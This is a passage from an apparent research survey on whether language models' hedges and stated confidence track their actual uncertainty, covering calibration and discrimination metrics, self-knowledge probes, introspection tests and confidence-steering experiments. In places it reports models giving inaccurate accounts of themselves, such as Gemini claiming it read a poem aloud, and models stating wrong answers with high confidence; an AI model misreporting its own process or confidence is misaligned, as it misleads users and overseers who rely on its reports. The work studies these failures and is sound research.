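A model may also give warnings out of habit. Dasu and colleagues recorded hedges only in fabricated answers, so their study doesn't show how often models gave the same warnings about real packages. A model that told every user to check that a package exists would look cautious on the impossible requests even if it hadn't recognised them as impossible. The refusals are better evidence of recognition, because the models almost never refused requests that could be fulfilled.

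The warnings also seem to have been more common for impossible tasks than for invented names. In 59% of the hedged answers, the code used only real components but came with a false claim about what it did. This kind of error made up 80% of all fabrications about impossible tasks but only 18% of those about invented packages and features. A model can learn warnings about famous impossibility results from textbooks, which often discuss them, but no text warns that an invented package such as "dotenv-vault-lite" doesn't exist.

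Giving instructions for something that may not exist resembles a puzzle raised by the philosopher G. E. Moore. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, yet it is absurd to assert, because asserting something normally implies believing it. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, found that 12 models mostly recognised such sentences as odd. The models accepted the sentences much more readily when the speaker was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet. But they often answered that a speaker might have said the sentence in situations where their separate ratings indicated that the speaker would not say it. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models learned the paradox as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers. The study didn't test whether models avoid such contradictions in their own answers.

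### The same words with different causes

Surface hedging is hedging that follows the style or topic of a text and not the model's own uncertainty. If t is the topic and style and u is the model's uncertainty, then for pure surface hedging

P(hedge | t, u) = P(hedge | t)

If a model has learned hedging only as a way of speaking, changing its uncertainty while keeping the topic and style fixed makes no difference to how often it hedges. Real models' hedges may depend partly on uncertainty and partly on topic and style.

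*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) counts anything a model writes about itself as introspective only if it is accurate and the internal state it describes helped cause it. Google's Gemini failed this test when it described writing a poem about elephants. It wrote that it had read the poem aloud several times, which it couldn't have done. It was probably imitating how human writers describe their work.

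A hedge learned as a way of speaking can still be a useful warning. If a model hedges on every medical question and gets medicine wrong more often than other subjects, its hedges will be more common in wrong answers, even though they depend only on the topic. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models hedged in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. This difference could come from hedging by topic or from models recognising when they are likely to be wrong.

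Suppose two users each ask a different assistant when the invented town of Orrendal first held its lantern festival. Both assistants reply, "I'm not certain, but I think it was in 1887."

The first assistant hedges because its familiarity signal for Orrendal is weak. When the user asks about Oktoberfest, it answers "1810" without a hedge. The second assistant hedges because the example answers about festivals in its training usually began with a hedge. It says "I'm not certain, but I think it was in 1810" about Oktoberfest, yet gives a year of birth for an invented chemist without hedging. If researchers strengthened the familiarity signal for Orrendal, the first assistant would state the false date outright, while the second would still hedge.

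## Measuring whether expressed doubt matches the model's uncertainty

Researchers can check an expression of doubt against whether the answer is right or against how uncertain the model was when it gave the answer. These checks can give different results. Suppose a model has learned a false date in training and gives the same date every time it is asked. Stating that date without a hedge misleads the user but accurately reflects the model's state.

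### Two models that are right 60% of the time

Calibration and discrimination both compare confidence with correctness. To measure calibration, researchers usually sort answers into bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · | acc(b) − conf(b) |

Here n_b of the N answers fall in bin b, acc(b) is the share of those that are right, and conf(b) is their average confidence. A calibrated model has an ECE of 0. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and AUROC is the usual measure.

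Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 60 right. Model A gives a confidence of 60% every time. Model B gives 90% for 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 30% for the other 50, of which 15 are right. Both have an ECE of 0.

To get the AUROC, pair each of the 60 right answers with each of the 40 wrong ones, which makes 2,400 pairs. For Model A every pair is a tie, and ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.5. For Model B the right answer has the higher confidence in 45 · 35 = 1,575 pairs and ties in 45 · 5 + 15 · 35 = 750:

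AUROC = (1,575 + 750/2) / 2,400 ≈ 0.81

A user of Model B can set aside the low-confidence answers and keep 50, of which 90% are right. Model A's confidence matches its accuracy equally well on average, but it doesn't help the user choose between answers. Conversely, a model that gave 99% confidence for every right answer and 98% for every wrong one would separate them perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but would be poorly calibrated, with an ECE of about 0.4.

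The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). It is sensitive to both properties, and lower is better. Model A scores 0.24 and Model B scores 0.15. The difference of 0.09 is Model B's resolution, which measures how much the accuracy in each bin differs from the overall accuracy.

Real models can resemble Model A. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared the confidence that Qwen2.5 models stated with how much ten sampled answers agreed. On 842 questions, recalibrated stated confidence had a lower expected calibration error than agreement (0.037 against 0.070), but agreement had twice the resolution and a better Brier score. The calibration error of the recalibrated confidence was low because it mostly stayed near 28%, the share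 of answers that were right.

Stated confidence also depended on how the researchers asked for it. When they asked for a number from 0 to 100, 87% of the replies were 90 or higher. They also let the models answer or pass, with 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. If the probability of being right is p, answering earns 3p − 2 points on average, so a model should answer whenever p is above two-thirds. Yet the models passed on 27% of the questions where they had given a confidence of 90 or higher.

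### Asking a model whether it knows the answer

Much of this research goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), an Anthropic study that used two kinds of self-assessment. For P(True), the model proposes an answer and then gives the probability that it is true. For P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", the model predicts, before proposing an answer, whether it will answer correctly.

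The model had to be trained to estimate P(IK). The researchers sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and used the fraction that were right as the target, so 20 right answers gave a target of two-thirds. They then trained a model with 52 billion parameters to predict these targets through an extra output. They tested it on other tasks to see whether the ability carried over, and compared it with a version trained on the first four tasks in this table. The figures are AUROCs.

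| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

After training on trivia alone, the model ranked arithmetic questions well but was only somewhat better than chance on three of the new tasks. It was also often poorly calibrated, mostly because it was underconfident. When the task was to supply the last word of a passage, it gave low probabilities to almost everything and had a Brier score of 0.431, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by giving 50% every time.

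These tasks were missing only from the confidence training. The model's pretraining had included plenty of code, for example, so the experiment doesn't show how P(IK) would behave on an unfamiliar subject. One example comes closer to testing this. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the model put the probability that it knew the answer at 18%. This rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame.

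A model could do well at predicting whether it knows an answer by judging how hard the question is for anyone. Kadavath and colleagues therefore compared two models with different pretraining data on questions that only one of them answered correctly. Each model's average P(IK), its estimated probability of knowing the answer, was about 0.47 on the questions it alone got right and 0.41 on those only the other got right. The scores partly reflect what the particular model knows, but general difficulty probably accounts for much more.

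Confidence given after an answer tends to be more informative than confidence given beforehand. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6's AUROC in mathematics was 0.500 before it solved the problems and 0.791 afterwards. The gains were modest for factual recall, which is what a question about an obscure name tests.

### Comparing the wording with repeated answers

Users mostly see words like "I think" and rarely see percentages. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, proposed comparing those words with the model's own uncertainty. They estimate the uncertainty by asking the same question again k times and counting contradictions. For a claim A and sampled claims A₁, …, A_k,

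conf(A) = 1 − (1/k) · Σᵢ 1[A contradicts Aᵢ]

They used k = 20. "Honolulu" and "Hawaii" count as consistent answers to where Barack Obama was born, but "1961" and "1962" count as contradictory answers to when he was born.

The other quantity is decisiveness, dec(A), the probability that a reader would give to the claim from the wording alone. Another language model acts as the judge. Its instructions include scored examples, such as 0.8 for a claim introduced by "I think" and 0.5 for each of two possibilities that a reply leaves open. The researchers compared its scores with a survey of how people interpret phrases such as "highly likely", and the two generally agreed. The faithfulness of a response R with n claims is then

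faithfulness(R) = 1 − (1/n) · Σ_A | dec(A) − conf(A) |

Suppose a model answers "I think it was in 1887" and 14 of 20 further samples give other years. The model's confidence is 0.3 and the answer's decisiveness is 0.8, so the faithfulness score is 0.5. The score would be just as low if the model had been certain but hedged heavily.

Average faithfulness depends on how often a model is uncertain, so the researchers gave each level of confidence equal weight in the average. On this measure, a model that never hedges scores 0.5. With an ordinary prompt, Gemini and GPT models scored between 0.52 and 0.57 because they answered decisively even when their sampled answers conflicted. Asking them to hedge when unsure raised the best score to 0.70, but the correlation between decisiveness and confidence was still weak.

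The study treats 0.5 as the baseline score for wording that ignores the model's confidence, but such wording can score much higher. If a model gave every answer with a decisiveness of 0.5, its decisiveness would differ from its confidence by 0.25 on average, and it would score 0.75, more than any model in the study. A rise in this score could therefore come from hedging that doesn't track confidence, so researchers should also report the correlation between decisiveness and confidence.

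The confidence estimate can also be too high when a model often declines to answer, because a sampled reply that declines counts as not contradicting the claim. If a model gives a year once, then declines in 18 of 20 further samples and gives other years in two, its estimated confidence in the first year is 0.9. This hardly mattered in 2024, when the models declined about 1% of questions under the ordinary prompt. It could matter a lot for a newer model that usually declines to answer questions about invented names.

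Repeated sampling is only one way to estimate intrinsic uncertainty, and the choice of method affects the result. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) scored the written reasoning of several models and found that decisiveness had a correlation of 0.63 with confidence based on token probabilities but only 0.10 with confidence based on resampling each step. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that, across 30 models, numerical statements of confidence had an average correlation of only 0.135 with the probability of the chosen answer.

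Gani and colleagues also found a clear case of a model hedging more without becoming more uncertain. After Llama 3.1 8B was further trained on examples of long reasoning, the decisiveness of its reasoning on graduate-level questions fell from 0.80 to 0.46. Its internal confidence, estimated partly from hidden states, rose slightly from 0.84 to 0.89.

### The cost of answering only when sure

A model could decline to answer whenever it was likely to be wrong if its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (May 2026), Yona, Geva and Matias argued that this separation is too weak and may remain so. In their view, models have become more factual mostly by learning more facts, and have improved much less at recognising which facts they lack. They report that AUROCs for factual questions mostly fall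 between 0.70 and 0.85.

To show the effect of this, they simulated 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong, with nearly perfect calibration and an AUROC of 0.71. They then withheld the least confident answers until wrong answers fell from 25% to 5% of all questions, which also discarded 52% of the right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, the loss of right answers was still about 28%, and it fell below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or higher.

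The 5% is a share of all questions, including those the system declines. Out of 100 questions, a user would get about 36 right answers and 5 wrong ones, so 12% of the answers given would be wrong. With the same simulated distributions, reducing this 12% to 5% would mean discarding about 97% of the right answers, although the 97% depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distributions at very high confidence.

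AUROC alone doesn't determine how many right answers a model loses by withholding those it has low confidence in. If Model B withheld its 50 low-confidence answers, its errors would fall from 40 to 5 per 100 questions, but it would lose 15 of its 60 right answers, or 25%. Yona, Geva and Matias therefore recommend plotting the whole trade-off between errors and lost right answers instead of reporting a single number.

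They propose that the model answer and express its doubt instead. Suppose a calibrated model is 60% confident in each of 100 answers. If it can only answer plainly or abstain, it must either present 40 false answers as facts or withhold 60 true ones. If it can hedge, it can give all 100 as possibilities to check. They would reserve the word "hallucination" for errors stated with confidence, so suitably hedged errors would no longer count, though they would be just as false. The benefit of hedging also depends on users treating hedged answers with caution.

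The hedges must also vary with the model's confidence, since a model that hedges every answer is no more useful than Model A. Yona, Geva and Matias argue that this is achievable in principle because the hedges only have to reflect the model's own state, specifically how likely it is to give a conflicting answer, rather than whether the answer is true. Some researchers already train models directly for this, as in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026).

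### Better probes, impatient users and consistent errors

The argument depends on discrimination remaining limited, but better probes might improve it, since a model may represent which of its answers are true in a form that nobody can yet read. Yona, Geva and Matias reply that the representation would have to work across the whole range of rare facts, and that existing truthfulness probes generalise poorly. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes a probe that improved calibration but not discrimination. Its ECE was 0.044, against 0.093 for the model's stated confidence, but the AUROCs were nearly equal, at 0.756 and 0.758. Forecasting is a hard case, though, because much of the uncertainty is about the future and no probe could remove it.

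The trade-off may be less severe for the newest models, since Gemini 4 Carbon made few errors on AA-Omniscience while answering most of the questions. But the benchmark doesn't measure how many of the questions the model left unanswered it would have got right.

Another objection is that users prefer decisive answers, especially for tasks such as coding and creative writing. Yona, Geva and Matias respond that their proposal concerns factual questions, and that a model can limit its hedge to one date or one line of code. They also address the worry that their approach would divert effort from making models more knowledgeable, replying that both are needed.

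The most serious difficulty is that a model can be consistently wrong. A model trained on conspiracy theories might give the same false answer in every sample. Its confidence would be 1, so a faithful answer would state the falsehood without a hedge. Yona, Geva and Matias accept this and call such errors "honest mistakes", which only better knowledge can fix.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that has the same meaning as all 15 further samples. According to *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026), consistency-based detectors do worse than chance on these errors. This is expected because the samples agree on all such errors by definition, but disagree on some right answers.

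Reasoning may make the problem worse. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared the same models with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, two independently sampled wrong answers were more likely to match with reasoning on.

### Consistent answers about unfamiliar things

Repeated sampling can reveal unfamiliarity when nothing in the question favours a particular answer. If a model gives a different year each time it is asked when Orrendal held its first lantern festival, its confidence in any one year is close to zero, and a faithful answer would hedge strongly.

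However, the wording of a question can suggest an answer. If someone asks where the "Polish Amarante municipal election" took place, a model might answer "Amarante" in all 20 samples. Its estimated confidence would then be 1, and stating plainly that the election took place there would get a perfect faithfulness score. Adding "but I'm not sure this election exists" would probably lower the score, even though it makes the answer better. Similarly, a model trained without examples of cats might label every cat a dog in every sample.

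The samples can also share a false assumption while disagreeing about the details. If twenty samples each give a different year for the start of the invented festival, they all still imply that it exists. The answer "The festival exists, but I'm very unsure when it began" would therefore match the model's uncertainty on both points, but would still leave the user believing the festival is real.

A familiarity signal could help in these cases, but counting contradictions would not detect it. A model might have a strong internal signal that a name is unknown, like the one Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma, and still give the same answer every time. A high faithfulness score therefore doesn't show that a model recognises unfamiliar inputs or that it reports recognising them.

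### What hedges reveal in recent models

A judge scores hedges by what they mean to people, but a model might use "perhaps" in its own consistent way. Liu and Cohan tested this in 13 models on 11 datasets in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (May 2026). For each phrase, they estimated the model's intrinsic confidence by repeated sampling and averaged it over the sentences containing that phrase. They then used this average to predict the model's confidence in other sentences with the same phrase.

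The predictions were off by an average of 0.08 to 0.16 within a dataset and 0.12 to 0.29 between datasets, depending on the model. For GPT-5, the error rose from 0.11 to 0.26, so the same phrase could indicate quite different levels of confidence on different kinds of question. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest errors, but the confidence levels for its different phrases were also among the most similar. If a model uses "probably" and "possibly" with almost the same confidence, that confidence is easy to predict, but the choice of phrase conveys little.

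Most models ranked the phrases in a similar order across datasets. Much of this similarity came from counting the absence of a hedge as a phrase. When Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences, the average rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though it hardly changed for Qwen3-1.7B. For many models, therefore, whether they hedge seems more informative than which hedge they choose. The prompt told the models to use these phrases when uncertain, so the results may not apply to ordinary conversations.

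*Wrong with Confidence*, from November 2026, studied how models hedge when they aren't asked to. Five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, received 142 factual questions, both complete and with a crucial detail missing. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined on about a third of the incomplete questions and answered the rest.

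The models did not hedge 75.3% of their wrong answers. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged answers 40% of the time, so hedging was somewhat informative. But hedging separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.56. Because hedges were rare, a yes-or-no measure of hedging would have had an AUROC of only 0.62 even if the models had hedged the same 24.7% of wrong answers and none of the right ones.

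The models hedged their wrong answers only slightly more often when the question was incomplete (27.3%) than when it was complete (22.3%), and the difference could be due to chance. They mentioned the missing context or stated what they had assumed in only 27 of 471 attempts at incomplete questions.

The 75.3% probably overstates how often the models sounded certain, because the raters didn't count words such as "likely" and "generally" as hedges. The prompt also asked for concise answers, which may have discouraged hedging. But asking models to give their confidence as a number doesn't solve the problem. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six developers, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that they gave a confidence of 80 or more for 72% of their wrong answers.

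These figures measure how well expressed doubt predicts errors, not whether it matches the models' uncertainty. *Wrong with Confidence* planned to ask the questions repeatedly but didn't, so some of the unhedged errors may be answers the models would have given every time.

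## Tests that separate awareness from imitation

Suppose a chatbot answers questions about famous festivals plainly and says it isn't sure about invented ones. It is natural to conclude that the chatbot is aware of what it doesn't know. The argument runs as follows:

1. The model hedges or declines more often on things it doesn't know than on things it does.
2. The best explanation is that it detects something about its own state, such as a failure to recall anything.
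3. Therefore, the model is aware of its ignorance.

Most of the eight models that Jung and Gonen checked abstained more on invented names than on common ones, but the base model trained on Classical Chinese showed no such pattern. Whether a model that does this is aware is mostly a matter of definition. Here, a model is "aware" if it has a signal about its own knowledge and uses that signal in what it says or does. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tests whether models can report their internal states and sets aside the separate question of whether they are conscious.

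The second premise is the weak one, because a model could have learned a rule such as "hedge when the name looks rare". Invented names often have odd spellings or unusual combinations of words, so the rule would produce the same behaviour. Someone who knew nothing about the model could apply the rule from the question alone. Qwen3-1.7B seems to follow a similar rule when it declines questions that mention a recent year.

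Awareness and imitation predict different behaviour when a name's appearance is misleading. Suppose a rare-looking name appeared thousands of times in one model's training data. A model that follows a rule of hedging on rare-looking names will still hedge, while a model that uses its own familiarity signal will answer.

### Matching the questions

In a clean test, researchers would invent a set of names, teach a model facts about a random half of them, and then ask it about them all. The two halves would look alike, so if the model hedged more on the untaught half, the names' appearance couldn't be the reason.

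Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, used a less direct version of this test, which keeps the question the same and changes the model. They gave trivia and mathematics questions to Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and trained probes to predict whether one model, say Llama, would answer correctly. Some probes used Llama's own activations after it processed the question, and others used Gemma's or Qwen's. If Llama's activations contain information about whether it will answer correctly that the other models' activations lack, probes using Llama's activations should predict more accurately.

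Across all the questions, another model's activations predicted whether a model would answer correctly about as well as its own did, for two of the three models on trivia and all three in mathematics. But any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the trivia questions, so a probe could predict Llama's success fairly well by predicting Gemma's. Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the same probes on only the questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On these questions, a model's own activations gave better predictions in all nine trivia comparisons, by about 5%, but still had no advantage in mathematics.

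The 5% may be an overestimate. A sign in Gemma's activations that Gemma will succeed helps predict Llama's success when the two models agree, but is misleading by definition when they disagree. This puts the probe that uses Gemma's activations at a disadvantage. The private signal could also be quite crude, such as a record of which topics each model is good at. As with other probes, the result doesn't show that the model uses the signal.

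Another approach is to adjust for surface cues statistically. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* gave GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without and then with an option to abstain. The model's confidence in the first round predicted its abstentions in the second. When the analysis also included the question's difficulty, how closely Wikipedia articles matched it, and a numerical summary of its wording and topic, the effect of confidence was about ten times as large as that of any other predictor.

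However, the summary of wording and topic captured only 23% of the variation between the questions, and the Wikipedia search failed for 320 of them. These controls could easily have missed a cue such as an odd-looking name. Another result from Gemma 3 27B suggests that such cues aren't the whole explanation. The model's activations at the end of the question, before the answer options, contained almost no information about its later confidence. If confidence depended only on how the question looked, it should have been detectable there.

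### Predicting itself and predicting others

Philosophers say that people have privileged access to their own minds. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you can notice directly but other people have to infer from your behaviour. Researchers can test for something similar in a model by checking whether it predicts itself better than another model can when given the same information.

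Comparing a model's report about itself with another model's guess can expose reports that only seem introspective. A model may correctly infer its own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it picks words. But *In-Context Neurofeedback* notes that a different model can infer the temperature just as well from the same prompt and text, so the first model's answer isn't evidence that it has privileged access to its own internal state.

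Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models about their own hypothetical behaviour. A typical question asked what the second character of the model's answer would be if it had to continue a list of animals. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning. They were poor at this at first, so the researchers trained each one on up to 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. They then trained other models on the same examples and tested everyone on new kinds of tasks. The figures show how often the predictions were right:

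| Predictor | Predicting Llama 3.1 70B | Predicting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so the difference can't be due only to one model being more capable. More training examples didn't close the gap, and GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%.

In a second experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 of Claude's answers. The training included no questions about hypothetical behaviour. GPT-4o's predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, which suggests it hadn't just memorised facts about itself.

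Llama had no advantage in predicting whether it would be swayed by a hint or a challenge such as "Are you sure?". It predicted itself correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted it correctly 76.5% of the time. The models also failed to predict features of long answers, such as the main character's name in a story. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts the second character of its answer by first working out the answer internally, which would be impossible for a whole story. They think a model could judge its own knowledge in a similar way, by internally generating possible answers and using their probabilities, but they didn't test whether models predict their own failures. Kadavath and colleagues addressed this by comparing two models, and found only a small effect.

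Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that Binder and colleagues didn't control for how similar the models were. Any model is more similar to itself than to another model, so it might predict itself better without having privileged access. Their own test used 21 open models, including some that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. For two nearly identical sentences, they measured a model's preference directly:

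Δdirect = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

Song and colleagues tested whether models have privileged access to their own knowledge of grammar. They calculated Δdirect, the difference between the log probabilities a model assigns to two sentences. They also asked the model which sentence was better English and calculated Δmeta, its preference between the two possible replies. If model A has privileged access, its Δmeta should match its own Δdirect more closely than it matches the Δdirect of a near-identical model B. They found no such advantage beyond what the models' similarity would predict, either for grammar or in a second experiment on predicting words.

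A model with privileged access to its own probabilities could still show no extra advantage on this test, so the lack of one is weaker evidence against such access than it seems. Suppose model A's replies are a noisy readout of its own probabilities, with a correlation of 0.25. If A's probabilities have a correlation of 0.8 with model B's, and the noise is random, A's replies will have a correlation of 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 with B's probabilities. The correlation rises steadily with the similarity between the models and reaches 0.25 for A itself, with no extra jump.

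Another result from the same experiment is stronger evidence against privileged access. A model's replies about grammar predicted even unrelated models' probabilities almost as well as its own, with a correlation only about 0.03 lower. The replies therefore seem to reflect mostly what all the models know about English. This doesn't settle whether models can detect missing facts, because their factual knowledge differs more. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the overall evidence on privileged access as mixed.

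### Monkeys and dolphins that could decline

Psychologists have a similar problem with animals, which can't describe their uncertainty. In a 1995 experiment, a dolphin had to press one paddle for a tone of 2,100 hertz and another for any lower tone. A third paddle let it decline the trial. The dolphin used the third paddle mostly for tones just below 2,100 hertz, which were the hardest to classify.

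This behaviour could reflect awareness of uncertainty, or the dolphin could have learned to avoid the tones themselves. Critics pointed out that it had made most of its mistakes on those tones and missed rewards as a result. A model could similarly learn to avoid rare-looking names.

Robert Hampton's 2001 experiment with rhesus monkeys largely avoids this objection. A monkey saw a picture and, after a delay, chose between a memory test and a smaller but guaranteed reward. It had to choose before the test pictures appeared. On some trials the test was compulsory, and the monkeys did worse on these than on the tests they chose. When they chose, nothing on the screen showed whether they had remembered the picture, so they couldn't have been avoiding particular pictures. They may still have relied on some other cue, such as how distracted they had been during the delay.

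### Delegating a question

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapted this approach to language models. In its Delegate Game, a model first receives 50 questions with a teammate's answers marked right or wrong. It then answers each new question or passes it to the teammate, aiming for the highest combined score. A model that can detect its own ignorance should delegate the questions it would get wrong.

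Ackerman had tested each model on the same questions beforehand, so he could compare its decisions in the game with its earlier results. He controlled for cues such as topic, length and type of answer. For models whose token probabilities were available, he also controlled for the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. After these controls, the correlation between answering correctly in the first test and choosing to answer in the game was significant for many of the models, but never higher than about 0.3. When he used the model's uncertainty in the first test instead of its correctness, the correlation reached almost 0.5 for the best model. Newer models generally did better, though all the models tested date from 2024 or 2025.

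The models also relied heavily on surface cues, which were often misleading. Almost 30% of the cues that made a model more likely to delegate were associated with questions it was better at. For example, several models delegated more when the answer was a number, even though they did better than average on those questions. This is what one would expect if the models had learned which questions sound hard. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the team more accurate than its better member, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two of the four question sets.

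Asking models to make a choice seems to reveal more than asking them to rate their confidence. When Ackerman asked the models how confident they were, their answers depended more on surface cues than their choices did and, in most cases, less on their uncertainty in the first test.

A model could also do well at this game without assessing its knowledge. The option to delegate is a token that competes with the answers. Suppose its score before the softmax is always 2. On a familiar question, the right answer scores 4 and the model gives it. On an unfamiliar question, all four answers score 1, so the model delegates. The model's knowledge affects this decision only through the answers' scores. Psychologists have raised the same objection to the animal experiments, since an animal might decline whenever no other response attracts it enough.

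Ackerman tested whether competition between tokens explains the result by having models first decide only whether to answer, then showing them the question again if they chose to answer. The effect was smaller but mostly remained, so competition probably explains only part of it. Under the definition of awareness used here, even this competition would count as using a confidence signal, though a very simple one.

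### Taking a second chance

Ackerman's other game tests whether a model can predict its own answer. The prompt says that the model's earlier answer to a question was wrong and asks for a different one, without showing the earlier answer. To avoid repeating itself, the model has to work out what it would have said.

Models sometimes change their answers for no clear reason, so Ackerman also ran a version in which the prompt said the earlier answer had been lost. The score is

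lift = (change rate when told it was wrong − change rate when told it was lost) / (1 − change rate when told it was lost)

If a model changes 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 50% when told it was wrong, its lift is (0.5 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.375, where a perfect score is 1.

Many models had a positive lift, but even the best changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. Ackerman checked whether the models were choosing at random, picking implausible options or making their choices noisier. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini had results on both multiple-choice question sets that none of these strategies could explain.

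A model that is told its earlier answer was wrong might avoid that answer by assuming the most obvious option is wrong and picking the second most plausible one. This strategy could work even if the earlier answer had been someone else's. To test for this, researchers could tell a model that a different model's answer was wrong and see whether it avoids that answer as well as it avoids its own.

### Injecting a thought

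The most direct test is to change a model's internal state and see whether its report changes. Changing features for known and unknown names, for instance, changed how often models declined to answer. Like Comșa and Shanahan, Lindsey counts a report as introspective only if it is accurate and depends on the state it describes, but he adds two conditions. The dependence must be internal, so a model that works out its state by reading its own earlier output doesn't qualify. The model must also represent the fact that it is in that state. A model pushed towards saying "love" might write "I am thinking about love" without having recognised that state before it wrote the word.

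Lindsey tested Claude models with a method called concept injection. To get a vector for "bread", he asked a model to talk about bread, recorded its activations, and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then added this vector to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.

When a concept vector was injected at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept. None of the production models claimed to detect anything in 100 trials without an injection. The vectors also didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree can't explain the result.

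The result depended heavily on the prompt, which had explained that researchers might inject thoughts. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had noticed the injection. Opus 4.1 also vividly described what the injected thought was like, but the experiment couldn't verify these descriptions. Lindsey's last criterion requires that the model represent its own state, and he acknowledges that he did not show this directly.

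*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) investigated how open models, mainly Gemma 3 27B, detect injected concepts. Some features respond to the injected vector and suppress others that would make the model answer "no". This resembles the circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for a familiar name suppress the default refusal. The researchers also tested whether concepts were easier to detect because their vectors pointed in one direction. Replacing that part of the vector cut detection from 66.1% to 39.0%, so the direction explains only part of the effect. It was associated with words like "facts" and "knowledge" at one end and "confused" and "ambiguous" at the other.

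Gemma's base model claimed to detect an injected concept about 40% of the time whether or not there was one, so its answers before post-training were imitation. Even in post-trained models, noticing an injected concept is a different ability from noticing missing knowledge, and a model could be good at one and bad at the other.

### Changing a model's confidence

Experiments that change a model's confidence come closer to testing whether it recognises its own ignorance. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, researchers added vectors to Gemma 3 27B's internal state to raise or lower its confidence on 500 questions, with an option to abstain. It abstained on 66.5% of questions under the strongest push towards low confidence and on 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence. The vectors were at most 6% as long as the model's own state, so this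 result avoids the problem of oversized vectors in earlier steering experiments.

The difficulty is how the researchers made the vector. They compared questions with a high and a low margin m, defined as

m = max(C₁, C₂, C₃, C₄) − C_abstain

where the first term is the model's confidence in its best answer and the second is its confidence in abstaining. A vector based on this difference might represent confidence, but it might also simply represent a preference for answering over abstaining. In the second case, it is no surprise that adding it changed how often the model abstained.

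The study attributes 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence from abstaining to answering. But the measure of this shift includes the model's probability of abstaining, which comes close to measuring the outcome itself.

The accuracy figures also suggest that Gemma's abstentions weren't very selective. Steering from low to high confidence raised the share of questions it answered from 33.5% to 93%, while the accuracy of those answers fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. If steering didn't change the answers it was already giving, it got about 51% of the additional questions right, compared with 59.2% of the original ones.

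Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, studied stated confidence in a task with no option to abstain. Gemma 3 27B saw a trivia question with its own earlier answer and rated how likely the answer was to be right. The model's internal state at the line break just after the answer strongly affected this rating. When the researchers replaced that state with one from a question where the model had been unsure, it stated lower confidence, although the question and answer were unchanged. Replacing it with a state from another high-confidence question didn't have this effect. None of the answers contained words like "maybe", so the model couldn't have based its rating on hedges in its answers.

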